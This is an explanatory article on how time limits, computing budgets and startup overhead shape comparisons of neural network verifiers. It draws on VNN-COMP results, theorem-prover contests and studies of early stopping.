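# Time limits and cactus plots in comparisons of neural network verifiers

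## What a verifier run returns and what the time limit decides

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, by Brix, Müller and colleagues, defines a verification problem by a network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network maps every input in the set to an acceptable output, or to find an input for which it does not. Some of these problems take a fraction of a second and others remain unsolved after days, so anyone who compares verifiers sets a time limit and stops each run that reaches it. The choice of limit can change which verifier ranks first.

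VNN-COMP is the field's annual competition. Its organisers run every entered tool on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition, which had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances, grouped into thirty benchmarks of related instances.

### One instance and its possible outcomes

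An instance is one verification question, made up of a network, a property and a time limit. In a typical instance from one of the 2026 benchmarks, the network is a small vision transformer that sorts images into ten classes, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The property concerns one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, and a perturbation radius ε of 1/255. An image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this radius lets each of the picture's 3,072 values move up to one level in either direction. The property holds if the network gives the same, correct class to every picture in the box of pictures this range allows. They can't all be tried, because the box can hold 3 to the power 3,072 pictures even when only whole levels are counted.

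The network computes a score for each class, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest of the others. The property holds if the smallest margin anywhere in the box is above zero, so the verifier must find the sign of that minimum.

A run can end in five ways. The points are those of VNN-COMP 2026.

| Outcome | What happened | What follows for the property | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
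| Proved | The tool showed that no input in the region violates the property | It holds, provided the tool is sound | 10 |
| Counterexample | The tool produced a violating input | It fails, and anyone can check this | 10 |
| Unknown | The tool stopped without an answer | Nothing | 0 |
| Timeout | The run reached the limit without an answer | Nothing | 0 |
| Error | The tool crashed, ran out of memory or met a layer it does not support | Nothing | 0 |

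An instance counts as solved if the tool proves the property or gives a valid counterexample within the time limit. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Competition logs use "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample, because the specification files describe the violation rather than the desired behaviour.

Checking a counterexample takes one pass through the network, but rounding can affect the result. In 2026 the organisers required the submitted input to lie exactly inside the allowed region, and they recomputed the network's output with the same software version for every tool. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result could not be used as evidence against another tool's proof. An instance with an invalid counterexample does not count as solved, even if the property is false. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise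 Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) already applied this rule. A late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples left Agate, a new entrant in 2026, with 955 incorrect results and a total score of zero, despite 254 accepted proofs.

"Unknown" and "timeout" both score zero points, but a longer limit might let a timed-out run succeed, while it would not help a run that stopped because the tool had nothing left to try. Logs do not always distinguish the two cases. For instance, the branch-and-bound loop in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) returns "Unknown" when time runs out. Anyone collecting results therefore needs the running time and the reason for stopping as well as the tool's answer.

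### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. Soundness matters most for proofs, because no single run of the network can confirm one. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples the input region, searches for extreme outputs, and answers "unsat" if the range it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so the tool's developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 21 instances built on image-generating networks, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, but also a 300-point penalty for two wrong answers.

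The organisers can catch a false proof only if some tool supplies a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT's count may be right, but the benchmark offered little chance of exposing a mistake, because its designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample.

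A tool whose method is sound on paper can also give wrong results in floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested two complete methods from α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2026, on networks with planted backdoors. One of them, GCP-CROWN, wrongly reported 97 of 100 images as safe and ended in an error on the other three. The implementation ignored rounding errors.

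Completeness concerns whether the tool reaches an answer. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, define a sound and complete algorithm as one that correctly decides whether the property holds "when given sufficient resources". Given unlimited time and memory, a complete verifier would settle every instance it supports, whereas an incomplete one may still stop with "unknown". Completeness also depends on the kind of network. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers claim it only for networks built on ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

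### The stages of a run

Most leading tools combine incomplete methods with a complete one and try the cheap steps first. A network small enough to work through by hand shows the order. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and its margin is

f(x) = 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5).

The property is that f(x) stays above zero. The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0, but the verifier does not know that.

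The run starts with an adversarial attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack takes some input, moves it repeatedly in the direction that lowers the margin, and brings it back into the allowed region whenever it leaves. If the margin drops below zero, the run ends with a counterexample. Here no counterexample exists, so the attack fails, but its failure doesn't prove that there are none. When counterexamples exist, attacks often find them quickly. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), α,β-CROWN found every counterexample on four image benchmarks before it reached its last stage. They are harder to find in SoundnessBench, a 2026 benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples from standard attacks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline tool that relies on PGD, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

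The verifier next computes a quick lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. The method CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network. The enclosure is exact when the ReLU's input has the same sign throughout the region. A ReLU whose input can take either sign is called unstable, and its lines leave a gap. Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, and with a flat lower line under ReLU(x), CROWN gives a bound of −0.9. A negative lower bound does not determine the sign of the true minimum, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN*.

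The tool then spends more time computing a tighter bound. The lower line under an unstable ReLU may have any slope between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. In the example, the best slope is 0.375, which raises the bound to −0.15, much closer to the true value but still inconclusive.

An incomplete tool can stop at this point, as SuperSimple does: it runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, then returns "unknown" if none of them settles the instance. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, 823 of 1,080 on safeNLP, a set of small text classifiers, and 92 of 186 on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Complete tools solved every instance in all three. SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples in safeNLP, so the instances it left unsolved there all needed proofs. On CIFAR-100, a harder image benchmark, it proved nothing,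 partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

A complete tool goes on to branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into the case where that ReLU's input is negative and the case where it is not, and computes a new bound for each. In the example, the tool splits on the sign of x. For x ≥ 0, both ReLUs become exact and the margin equals 0.1 + x, which is at least 0.1. For x < 0, ReLU(x) is 0, the range of the other ReLU's input shrinks, and the bound is again 0.1. Both subproblems have positive bounds, so the property holds. If either bound had stayed negative, the tool would have split that subproblem again. The tool stops when no subproblem remains, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. Some tools split the input region instead of the ReLUs.

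Verifiers commonly work in stages, though the details differ between tools. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first samples for counterexamples, then tries two successively tighter approximations, and then uses an exact analysis where possible. It continues until it has a proof or reaches the time limit.

### Why the last stage can take so long

Each split turns one subproblem into two. Wang and colleagues note that branch and bound on ReLUs guarantees an answer once it has split every unstable ReLU. With k unstable ReLUs, that can mean 2 to the power k subproblems, which is about a million for 20 and a billion for 30. A tool that handles 10,000 subproblems a second would finish the full tree in under two minutes for 20 unstable ReLUs, about 30 hours for 30, and three and a half years for 40.

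In practice, tools avoid most of this tree because a positive bound near the top removes everything below it. Tighter bounds remove more but take longer to compute, which explains much of why tools change rank as the time limit grows. Difficulty therefore depends less on the size of the network than on how many ReLUs remain unstable and how early the bounds can close a branch. A larger perturbation radius widens the range of every ReLU's input, which tends to leave more of them unstable. The 2026 benchmark Relusplitter isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more of them, which makes the same property harder to verify.

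Better engineering probably won't remove the problem entirely, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and no known method solves such problems in polynomial time in the worst case. Another 2026 benchmark illustrates the link to other NP-complete problems by encoding random logic formulas as ReLU networks, so that a counterexample is exactly an assignment that makes the formula true.

### What a time limit does to a complete tool

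*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. A complete verifier never returns 0, but real tools do under a time limit, so the limit makes a complete tool incomplete in practice. Wang and colleagues deliberately stop branch and bound early and keep the bound reached so far, which is still sound.

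Timeouts can leave a large uncertainty in the results even with generous limits. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the 2026 benchmarks, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, with rates ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. For the network with the most timeouts, the tool certified 60.3% of the test images as correctly classified and robust. The true figure would be 74.6% if all the images with timeouts were robust. Treating a timeout as a "no" would report only the lower figure.

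Kaulen then drew 60 instances from these runs for the competition, 42 that α,β-CROWN had solved within 1,000 seconds and 18 that it had not. In VNN-COMP 2026, where the limits on this benchmark averaged 360 seconds, the same tool solved 38. Different hardware and settings, rather than the time limit, may account for part of the difference. A result such as "38 of 60" is therefore an incomplete description of α,β-CROWN without the time limit and the machine used.

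The ranking of two tools can depend on the time limit, which makes it hard to say which tool is better. Suppose two tools run on the same ten instances. Tool A answers six of them within 3 seconds each and gives up on the other four. Tool B answers none in the first 5 seconds of a run, but nine within an hour. Anyone who publishes a comparison has to choose a limit, and readers have to judge whether a different limit would change the ranking.

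## Choosing the time limit within a fixed computing budget

A longer time limit uses more machine time, and most comparisons have only so much of it. In the worst case every run lasts until the limit, so the cost is

number of tools × number of instances × time limit.

Running four tools on 300 instances with a limit of 600 seconds could take 720,000 seconds, or 200 hours on one machine. Extra machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the total computing time. Anyone who doubles the limit without changing the budget or the tools has to halve the number of instances, unless they rely on many runs finishing early.

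CASC, an annual contest for programs that prove theorems in first-order logic, uses the same relation for planning. To find how many problems the contest has time for, Pelletier and Sutcliffe (2001), in *CASC*, divide the available machine time by the product of the number of entrants and the time limit. They treat the result as a lower bound, because some attempts succeed early and leave time for more problems. TPTP, the project behind the contest's problem library, instead solves the equation for the time limit, with a minimum of 120 seconds per problem.

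### VNN-COMP's six-hour cap

VNN-COMP applies the constraint to each benchmark separately. Whoever proposes a benchmark also chooses its time limits, which may differ from instance to instance. Ladner and colleagues report that the limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours under the 2026 rules, and Kaulen and colleagues give the same rule for 2025. In practice, benchmarks can exceed the cap. In 2026, the limits totalled 15 hours for LinearizeNN, a set of aircraft taxiing controllers, and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark.

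The time limits of all thirty benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours. If thirteen tools entered every benchmark and always ran to the limit, they would need about 1,900 hours, or eighty days on one machine. Most tools enter only some of the benchmarks, but the organisers still say the cost of renting machines is high. In 2026 they published their evaluation platform so that teams could test their tools on their own servers first.

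A proposer can divide the six hours in very different ways:

| Instances | Limit for each | Example | Standard error at a 50% solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,600 s | Collins Aerospace, an object-detection benchmark (average limit) | 20.4 points |
| 45 | 480 s | Traffic sign recognition | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 216 s | An example in the competition rules | 5.0 points |
| 186 | 116 s | ACAS Xu | 3.7 points |
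| 1,080 | 20 s | safeNLP | 1.5 points |

The standard error measures how far a solve rate is likely to differ by chance from the tool's true rate. For a tool that solves a share p of n instances, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half. A tool that would solve half of all instances of some kind could easily solve anywhere from one to five in a sample of six, but in a sample of 1,080 it would usually solve between 508 and 572. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it requires four times as many instances, which leaves a quarter of the time for each within a fixed budget.

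The organisers of the first two CASC contests, in 1996 and 1997, chose the number of problems to reach a target precision. They asked for 85% confidence and a tolerance of 15 percentage points, which takes 1.44² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.15², or about 23 problems. (About 85% of a normal distribution lies within 1.44 standard deviations of its mean.) A tolerance of 5 points at the same confidence takes 208 problems. Under VNN-COMP's cap, 208 instances would get about 104 seconds each.

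These calculations assume that the instances are independent draws from the population of interest. The 1,080 safeNLP instances were chosen at random from a larger set, but they all concern networks with the same small architecture. The error of 1.5 points therefore applies to similar questions about similar networks, and is a poor guide to verification in general. CASC had a related problem in 1998, when a large group of near-identical problems skewed the results, and the organisers limited the number of very similar problems the following year. However, when two tools run on the same instances, much of the sampling error is common to both, so the difference between their solve rates can be more precise than either rate.

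### Limits in use

Outside the competition, researchers set their own limits. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, allowed 600 seconds per instance in a study of timeouts. Konstantin Kaulen allowed 1,000 seconds in the 60,000 runs that preceded his 2026 benchmark. The table lists these with limits from VNN-COMP and CASC. Where the organisers list only a total for a benchmark, the table gives the average per instance.

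| Limit | Where | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | safeNLP | 2024, reused in 2026 | To meet the competition's time constraints |
| 30 s (average) | CORA benchmark, image classifiers | 2024, reused in 2026 | To encourage fast verification |
| 100 s | Vision transformer benchmark | 2023, reused in 2026 | None; the total is 5.6 hours |
| 116 s | ACAS Xu | 2023, reused in 2026 | To fit 186 instances into six hours |
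| 180 s (minimum) | Most CASC contests | 1996–2001 | To let every prover get reasonably deep into its search |
| 480 s | Traffic sign recognition | 2023, reused in 2026 | To fit 45 instances into six hours |
| 600 s | König's study | 2025 | None |
| 900 s (average) | LinearizeNN | 2024, reused in 2026 | None; the total exceeds the cap |
| 1,000 s | Kaulen's preliminary runs | 2026 | To find instances that remain unsolved within a substantial budget |
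| 3,600 s (average) | Collins Aerospace | 2026 | None; the total is exactly six hours |

The time limits in different rows are not directly comparable because the hardware differs. König used H100 GPUs, which are far more powerful than the A10G cards available to VNN-COMP entrants, so 600 seconds allows more computation on König's machines than in the competition.

Many of these limits follow from the budget and have little to do with users' needs. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The present limit of 116 seconds is the six-hour budget (21,600 seconds) divided by 186 instances, rounded down. For TLLVerifyBench, a benchmark of specially structured networks, the proposer's script takes the time limit as an input and includes as many networks as fit in six hours. Proposers can also use earlier results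 to set limits. Relusplitter's proposers shortened the limits for its original instances after looking at previous competitions, then gave the harder, rewritten versions three times as long.

The CORA benchmark is the clearest exception. The cap allowed 120 seconds for each of its 180 instances, but their limits add up to only an hour and a half. Its proposers argue that verifying a single instance can take days, which is often hard to justify in practice, and they chose a small limit to encourage faster tools. The benchmark also compares three ways of training a network, two of which aim to make it easier to verify. A short limit suits this comparison because the effect of such training should be visible within seconds.

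### How much of the budget goes to timeouts

A run that times out uses the full time limit, while a run that solves its instance in two seconds uses only two seconds however high the limit is. Timeouts can therefore use up most of the budget even when they are a minority of the runs.

König ran three branch-and-bound verifiers on 5_100, a fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits. The instances were the 960 of the first 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. If every unsolved run lasted the full 600 seconds, the hours of running time divide as follows.

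| Tool | Solved | Total GPU hours | Hours on unsolved instances | Average time per solved instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 868 | 31.4 | 15.3 | 67 s |
| VeriNet | 580 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 21 s |
| Oval | 430 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 20 s |

Oval left 530 instances unsolved, and these took about 88 of its 91 hours. It ran almost three times as long as α,β-CROWN and solved half as many instances. The weakest tools in a comparison can therefore use most of the computing time, unless they return "unknown" early.

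The assumption that unsolved runs last until the limit seems reasonable here, but it fails for α,β-CROWN on Conv Big, another of König's networks. The tool left 11 instances unsolved, which would have taken 1.83 hours at 600 seconds each. Its total for all 929 instances was only 1.50 hours, so some of the unsolved runs must have stopped early.

The same arithmetic can show whether a shorter limit would have been enough. On König's 500 vision transformer instances, α,β-CROWN solved 251 and used 41.86 GPU hours. The 249 unsolved instances account for 41.5 of those hours if they all ran to the limit. That leaves about 1,300 seconds for all the solved instances, so at most 13 of them can have needed more than 100 seconds. A 100-second limit would have kept at least 238 of the 251 results and cut the computing time to about 7 hours. We can't draw the same conclusion for 5_100, because α,β-CROWN's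 solved instances took 67 seconds on average and many of them may have needed several minutes.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

To recover some of this time, König's study uses a classifier to predict timeouts. Every 10 seconds during a run, the classifier estimates whether the verifier will finish before the limit. If the classifier is at least 99% confident that the verifier won't, the run ends with the answer "unknown".

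Some of the classifier's inputs stay fixed during branch and bound, such as the first lower bound and the number of unstable ReLUs. Others change as the verifier progresses, including the current bounds, the depth of the tree and the share of branches already settled. For each 10-second checkpoint, König trained a separate random forest, in which 200 decision trees vote on the answer. The data came from complete runs of the three verifiers on up to eleven benchmarks. For each benchmark, König repeatedly trained the classifiers on four fifths of the instances and simulated early stopping on the remaining fifth.

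On average the method cut running time by 64%. Among runs that lasted beyond the first 10 seconds, it stopped 85% of those that would have timed out and 5% of those that the verifier would have solved. For Oval on 5_100, the time fell from 90.8 to 7.9 GPU hours with none of the 430 solved instances lost. The method did worse where one outcome, solved or unsolved, was rare. On the Marabou benchmark, it wrongly stopped 53% of the solvable instances that VeriNet was still working on after 10 seconds, but there were few of these, so VeriNet lost 8 of its 176 solved instances. On Conv Small, where α,β-CROWN had only one unsolved instance, the method saved a fifth of the time and lost 10 solved instances out of 979.

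Someone who has to verify thousands of similar inputs with one tool could gain a great deal from early stopping, but its value for comparing tools is less certain. The classifier needs training runs at the full limit for each tool and benchmark, and the 64% saving doesn't include the computing time for those runs. Its mistakes also affect tools unequally. On Marabou, VeriNet lost eight instances, Oval two and α,β-CROWN one. The order of the tools stayed the same on all ten benchmarks where König ran more than one tool, but a loss of eight could easily reverse a close result. A comparison that uses early stopping should at least rerun a random sample of the stopped instances to the full limit.

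### Fewer instances or less time for each

If the computing budget is too small, researchers can drop instances or shorten the time limit. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown studied this choice for solvers of other hard problems in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs* (2010). They used two solvers for SAT, the problem of finding an assignment that makes a logic formula true, and CPLEX, a commercial program for optimisation with whole-number variables. Each solver has dozens of parameters that change how it searches.

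The experiment had six cases, each pairing a solver with a set of instances. In each case, the researchers ran the solver's default settings and 999 random alternatives on every instance. Each run was limited to 5 seconds in the three easier cases, which had 2,000 instances each, and to 300 seconds in the three harder ones, which had 100 to 140. The researchers then used the recorded times to simulate smaller comparisons without rerunning the solvers. They drew some training instances, cut all the runs off at a shorter limit and picked the settings with the lowest average time, counting an unsolved instance as ten times the limit. They measured how well those settings did on other instances at the full limit and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

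In most cases, using many instances and a short limit worked better for picking a single winner. In one case, which used hard problems from hardware verification, the best plan for a budget of 150 seconds per candidate was to run all 50 training instances for only 3 seconds each, a hundredth of the full limit. The short runs were informative because settings that solved many instances quickly also tended to do well with more time. Researchers commonly set the limit so high that runs rarely reach it, and then use fewer instances. Hutter and colleagues suggest that using more instances with a shorter limit is often more reliable.

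In one of the CPLEX cases, however, with 100 seconds per candidate, running 20 instances for up to 5 seconds each gave a better choice than running 200 for up to half a second each. This was probably because the instances were all of similar difficulty. Even the best settings needed about 0.9 seconds on average, so the half-second limit cut off many of the runs that would have shown which settings were good. A short limit works only if good candidates can solve a fair number of instances within it.

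Ranking all the candidates needed longer limits than picking one. Hutter and colleagues showed this most directly with results from the 2007 SAT Competition, in which ten finalists had up to 5,000 seconds on each of 234 industrial instances. They counted how often a comparison that used less computing time put two solvers in the opposite order from a comparison on held-out instances at the full limit. An accurate ranking needed a long limit, but around 300 seconds was enough to find one very good solver, and the solvers chosen at that limit were slightly better than those chosen at 5,000 seconds. They attributed this unexpected result to the small number of instances and to rankings that varied from one instance to the next. If the competition had only a tenth of its computing time, they would shorten the limit before dropping instances.

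Verifiers are more like the ten SAT finalists than like 1,000 versions of one solver, since different teams built them around different methods. A comparison meant to rank a whole field of verifiers should therefore tend to use a longer limit than a comparison meant to find a good tool to use. Hutter and colleagues also warn that very short limits favour algorithms that perform well early but may do poorly in longer runs. This matters for verifiers because some spend their first seconds on quick attacks and bounds, while others start a computationally heavy search at once.

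Earlier evidence on short time limits was mixed. Hutter and colleagues cite work from 1991 in which short limits led to misleading conclusions about learning systems, and a 2001 comparison of SAT solvers that gave much the same results at three limits.

The choice of instances also matters. In the hardware verification case, more than a third of the instances remained unsolved after 300 seconds under all 1,000 solver settings, and about a tenth took almost no time under any setting. Instances that no tool solves use the most computing time in a comparison and don't help distinguish the tools. CASC tries to avoid both extremes by using problems that some provers, but not all, are expected to solve. Using one tool's results to decide which instances are too hard is risky, because the remaining instances may suit that tool.

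### The Peter Principle Point

In theorem proving, Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner described a "Peter Principle Point", named after the idea that employees are promoted until they reach a job they can't do. TPTP's *Resource Limit Independence* defines it as the point beyond which a linear increase in resources has little effect on what a prover solves. Every prover is supposed to have one, so the advice is to give each prover enough resources to reach it and then count the problems it can solve. If every tool has passed its point, the exact limit should hardly matter.

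Branch and bound gives some reason to expect similar behaviour from verifiers. At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 subproblems a second, a tool can search the full tree for 20 unstable ReLUs in about 100 seconds. In an hour, 36 times as long, it can search the full tree for only 25. If few instances fall within that narrow range of difficulty, the longer limit will barely change the number solved.

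But a flat stretch in the results doesn't prove that a tool has reached its limit. Some provers try one strategy briefly, then start again with another, an approach that Gandalf introduced to CASC in 1997. They may solve almost nothing new while one strategy is failing, then improve suddenly when the next begins. A staged verifier can do the same when it moves from quick bounds to branch and bound. NNV, for instance, turns to exact analysis only after its approximations have failed. Pilot runs that stopped just before that stage would show a plateau and miss the improvement a few seconds later.

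The mix of instances can also remove the plateau. Kaulen designed his 2026 benchmark to spread out the difficulty of its instances. α,β-CROWN solved 12 of the 60 instances within 10 seconds, 24 within 100 seconds, and 42 within 1,000 seconds. The first tenfold increase in the limit added 12 solved instances and the second added 18, so the results suggest no natural time limit.

Finally, whether extra time has "little effect" depends on how close the tools are. An extra hour that lets a tool solve three more instances out of 500 may not matter to someone who wants a rough idea of what the tool can do, but it could decide first place between two tools that are two instances apart.

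### Setting the limit before the final runs

A short limit makes the most sense when the tool will have to answer many questions quickly, for example when developers check a network again after each round of training. It also lets the budget cover more instances and wastes less time on timeouts. The comparison may be only slightly less accurate if the fast tools also solve the most instances. At the first CASC in 1996, the organisers ranked the provers both by problems solved and by solutions per unit of time, and the two rankings agreed in both divisions. They dropped the second measure the following year. This result gives some support for short limits, but it comes from one event and from provers whose methods differ from those of neural network verifiers.

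A long limit makes more sense when a proof is worth waiting for. A manufacturer that wants to certify an aircraft component may need to verify its network only once, and is unlikely to reject a tool because a proof takes several hours. Researchers who develop methods for hard instances also need long limits, since a short one may end the run before the new method starts. When the aim is to estimate how many of a network's answers are robust, each timeout widens the range of possible results.

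The time limit should therefore depend first on the intended use. If users will wait ten seconds, the limit should be about ten seconds on comparable hardware, and the rest of the budget can go toward running more instances. If the intended use doesn't suggest a limit, a pilot experiment can help to find one.

Suppose a team has 240 machine hours and wants to compare four verifiers. It draws 20 instances at random and runs each tool on each one for up to 1,800 seconds, which takes at most 40 hours. From the recorded times, the team can work out what each tool would have solved under any shorter limit, unless the tool changes its behaviour with the limit, as some do. The following results are invented for illustration.

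| Limit | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Tool D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 s | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 300 s | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 600 s | 11 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 1,200 s | 11 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| 1,800 s | 11 | 13 | 8 | 7 |

Each tool needs its own column, because a total could hide a tool that still solves more instances when given more time. Tools A, C and D solve no more instances after 600 seconds and B solves only one more, so 600 seconds looks like a reasonable choice. With a limit of 150 seconds, each of the four tools would have missed at least two instances that it solves with more time.

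The team has at least 200 hours left, enough to run all four tools on 300 instances with a 600-second limit even if every run times out. The pilot gives a more realistic estimate. At that limit, the tools solved 38 of their 80 runs. If the solved runs took 60 seconds on average, the mean over all runs was about 344 seconds, and 200 hours would cover about 520 instances. Planning for 450 leaves a margin in case the final set is harder, and lowers the standard error of a 50% solve rate from 2.9 points with 300 instances to 2.4.

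A pilot of 20 instances is enough to reveal a large gain from running past 600 seconds, but not a moderate one. If a tool solves none of the 20 between 600 and 1,800 seconds, the true share of such instances could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With a share of 14%, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The team could use a larger pilot, or set aside some computing hours to rerun a random sample of the final timeouts with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

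The team should then write down the time limit, the number of instances and the rule for any reruns before the final runs begin, and keep the pilot instances out of the final set. If it saw the final results first, it could choose a limit of 150 seconds to put tool A ahead or 600 seconds to put tool B ahead, and defend either as normal for the field.

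## Startup time and tools that adapt to the limit

Under a 600-second limit, some tools have less than 600 seconds for verification because of startup overhead, the time a tool needs before it begins to work on the instance. A typical run first starts an interpreter, loads libraries, acquires a GPU, reads the network and the property, and converts both into the tool's own format. Whoever sets the limit has to decide which of these steps count towards it.

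### What to include in the running time

Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a run, while CPU time adds up the time used by all the processor cores. A program that keeps 64 cores busy for 10 seconds uses 640 seconds of CPU time, but one that does most of its work on a GPU may use very little. Limits on CPU time would therefore favor GPU tools over parallel CPU tools, so a comparison that includes both needs wall-clock limits. CPU time is still worth recording, because if a repeated run takes more wall-clock time but the same CPU time, the tool was probably waiting, perhaps for a GPU that another run was using.

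Both measurements get harder when a tool starts other programs, as many verifiers do. Wendler, Beyer and Löwe (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking*, warn that the standard Linux command "time" may leave out the CPU time of subprocesses. If a script stops a run by killing only the main process, the subprocesses may also keep running and slow the next run by taking cores and memory from it. Wendler and colleagues recommend control groups, a Linux kernel feature that tracks every process a run starts, so that a script can measure and stop them together. Their free program BenchExec, which the main competitions for software verifiers and SAT solvers use, relies on control groups.

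Many verifiers bound subproblems in large batches, and a tool that checks the time only between batches may overrun the limit. If the limit is 100 seconds and each batch takes 3, an answer could arrive at 102 seconds. The simplest rule is to measure time with the external script's clock and not count late answers. The script can allow a few extra seconds for an orderly shutdown, provided it records when the answer appeared.

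Whether to time format conversion is less clear. VNN-COMP asks each team for one script that prepares an instance and another that runs the tool on it. In a private comparison, it makes sense to leave conversion untimed if users will convert a network once and then check hundreds of properties. But developers could also use untimed preparation to do part of the analysis, such as computing bounds, so the rules should allow only conversion during preparation.

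### How VNN-COMP measures startup overhead

The organisers add trivial instances with tiny networks to each tool's runs and take the tool's shortest running time over all instances as its overhead. Verifying a tiny network takes almost no time, so nearly all of the overhead should be startup. The table gives the 2025 overhead figures from Kaulen and colleagues and the share of each of three time limits that the overhead would use up without a correction.

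| Tool | Overhead | Share of 20 s | Share of 216 s | Share of 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 s | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| SobolBox | 2.7 s | 13.5% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| NeuralSAT | 5.9 s | 29.5% | 2.7% | 0.16% |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.0 s | 30.0% | 2.8% | 0.17% |
| PyRAT | 6.0 s | 30.0% | 2.8% | 0.17% |
| CORA | 10.9 s | 54.5% | 5.0% | 0.30% |
| NNV | 14.2 s | 71.0% | 6.6% | 0.39% |

Startup time hardly matters when the limit is an hour. But with safeNLP's 20-second limit, NNV would have 5.8 seconds left for verification and nnenum would have 19.1, more than three times as long.

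Under the 2025 rules, the organisers used the overhead only to adapt the time limits. They gave no formula, but elsewhere in the rules they described subtracting the overhead from the total running time. The two descriptions agree if each tool receives its overhead on top of the stated limit. For a running time T, an overhead s and a limit L,

T − s ≤ L exactly when T ≤ L + s.

On this reading, NNV could run for 34.2 seconds on a safeNLP instance and nnenum for 20.9, which leaves each 20 seconds to work. Kaulen and colleagues add that the overhead did not affect the scores, because the competition no longer gave a bonus for speed. The overhead could still affect them indirectly, since a longer limit may let a slow-starting tool finish an instance that it would otherwise miss. In the worst case, the correction would also raise NNV's total running time on the 1,080 safeNLP instances from six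 hours to 10.3.

A tool's shortest running time tends to understate its overhead. If startup varies between 6 and 9 seconds, the organisers count only 6 seconds as overhead. Tiny networks also load almost instantly, while VGGNet16, one of the competition's image classifiers, takes longer because it has 138 million parameters. That extra loading time is counted as verification time.

A single figure for startup overhead can also misrepresent a tool that has more than one mode, and this affected third place in 2021. That year the organisers subtracted each tool's overhead from its running times and gave extra points to the fastest tools on each instance. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that the verifier ERAN took 3.7 seconds to start on the CPU and 7.1 seconds on the GPU. The organisers used the shorter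 time for both modes, so ERAN's GPU runs appeared 3.4 seconds slower than they should have. For example, a GPU run of 9.1 seconds would count as 5.4 seconds instead of 2.0.

When the organisers subtracted one overhead per tool, Oval had 582.0 points and ERAN had 581.1. When they subtracted the overhead of the mode that ERAN had actually used, ERAN's score rose to 643.4 and Oval's fell to 581.8. The order also depended on how they judged contradictory answers, and they gave both tools third place.

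Published overheads go out of date quickly. Ladner and colleagues list CORA's overhead as 1.0 second in 2026, down from 10.9, and NNV's as 8.2 seconds, down from 14.2, while SobolBox's rose from 2.7 to 7.4. NeuralSAT's fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. If that listing is correct, the change must have come from the installation, the machine or the measurement. Anyone correcting for startup time should therefore measure it on the machines used for the comparison.

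### Whether to subtract the overhead

Subtracting startup time helps isolate the speed of the verification algorithm. Bak and colleagues explain that importing TensorFlow and acquiring a GPU can take about 5 seconds, while some ACAS Xu instances take less than a second to verify. Without this correction, a speed comparison on those instances would mostly measure startup time. In 2021, a tool called RPM had a much larger overhead of 52.2 seconds, which is 45% of the 116-second limit on ACAS Xu, the only benchmark it entered.

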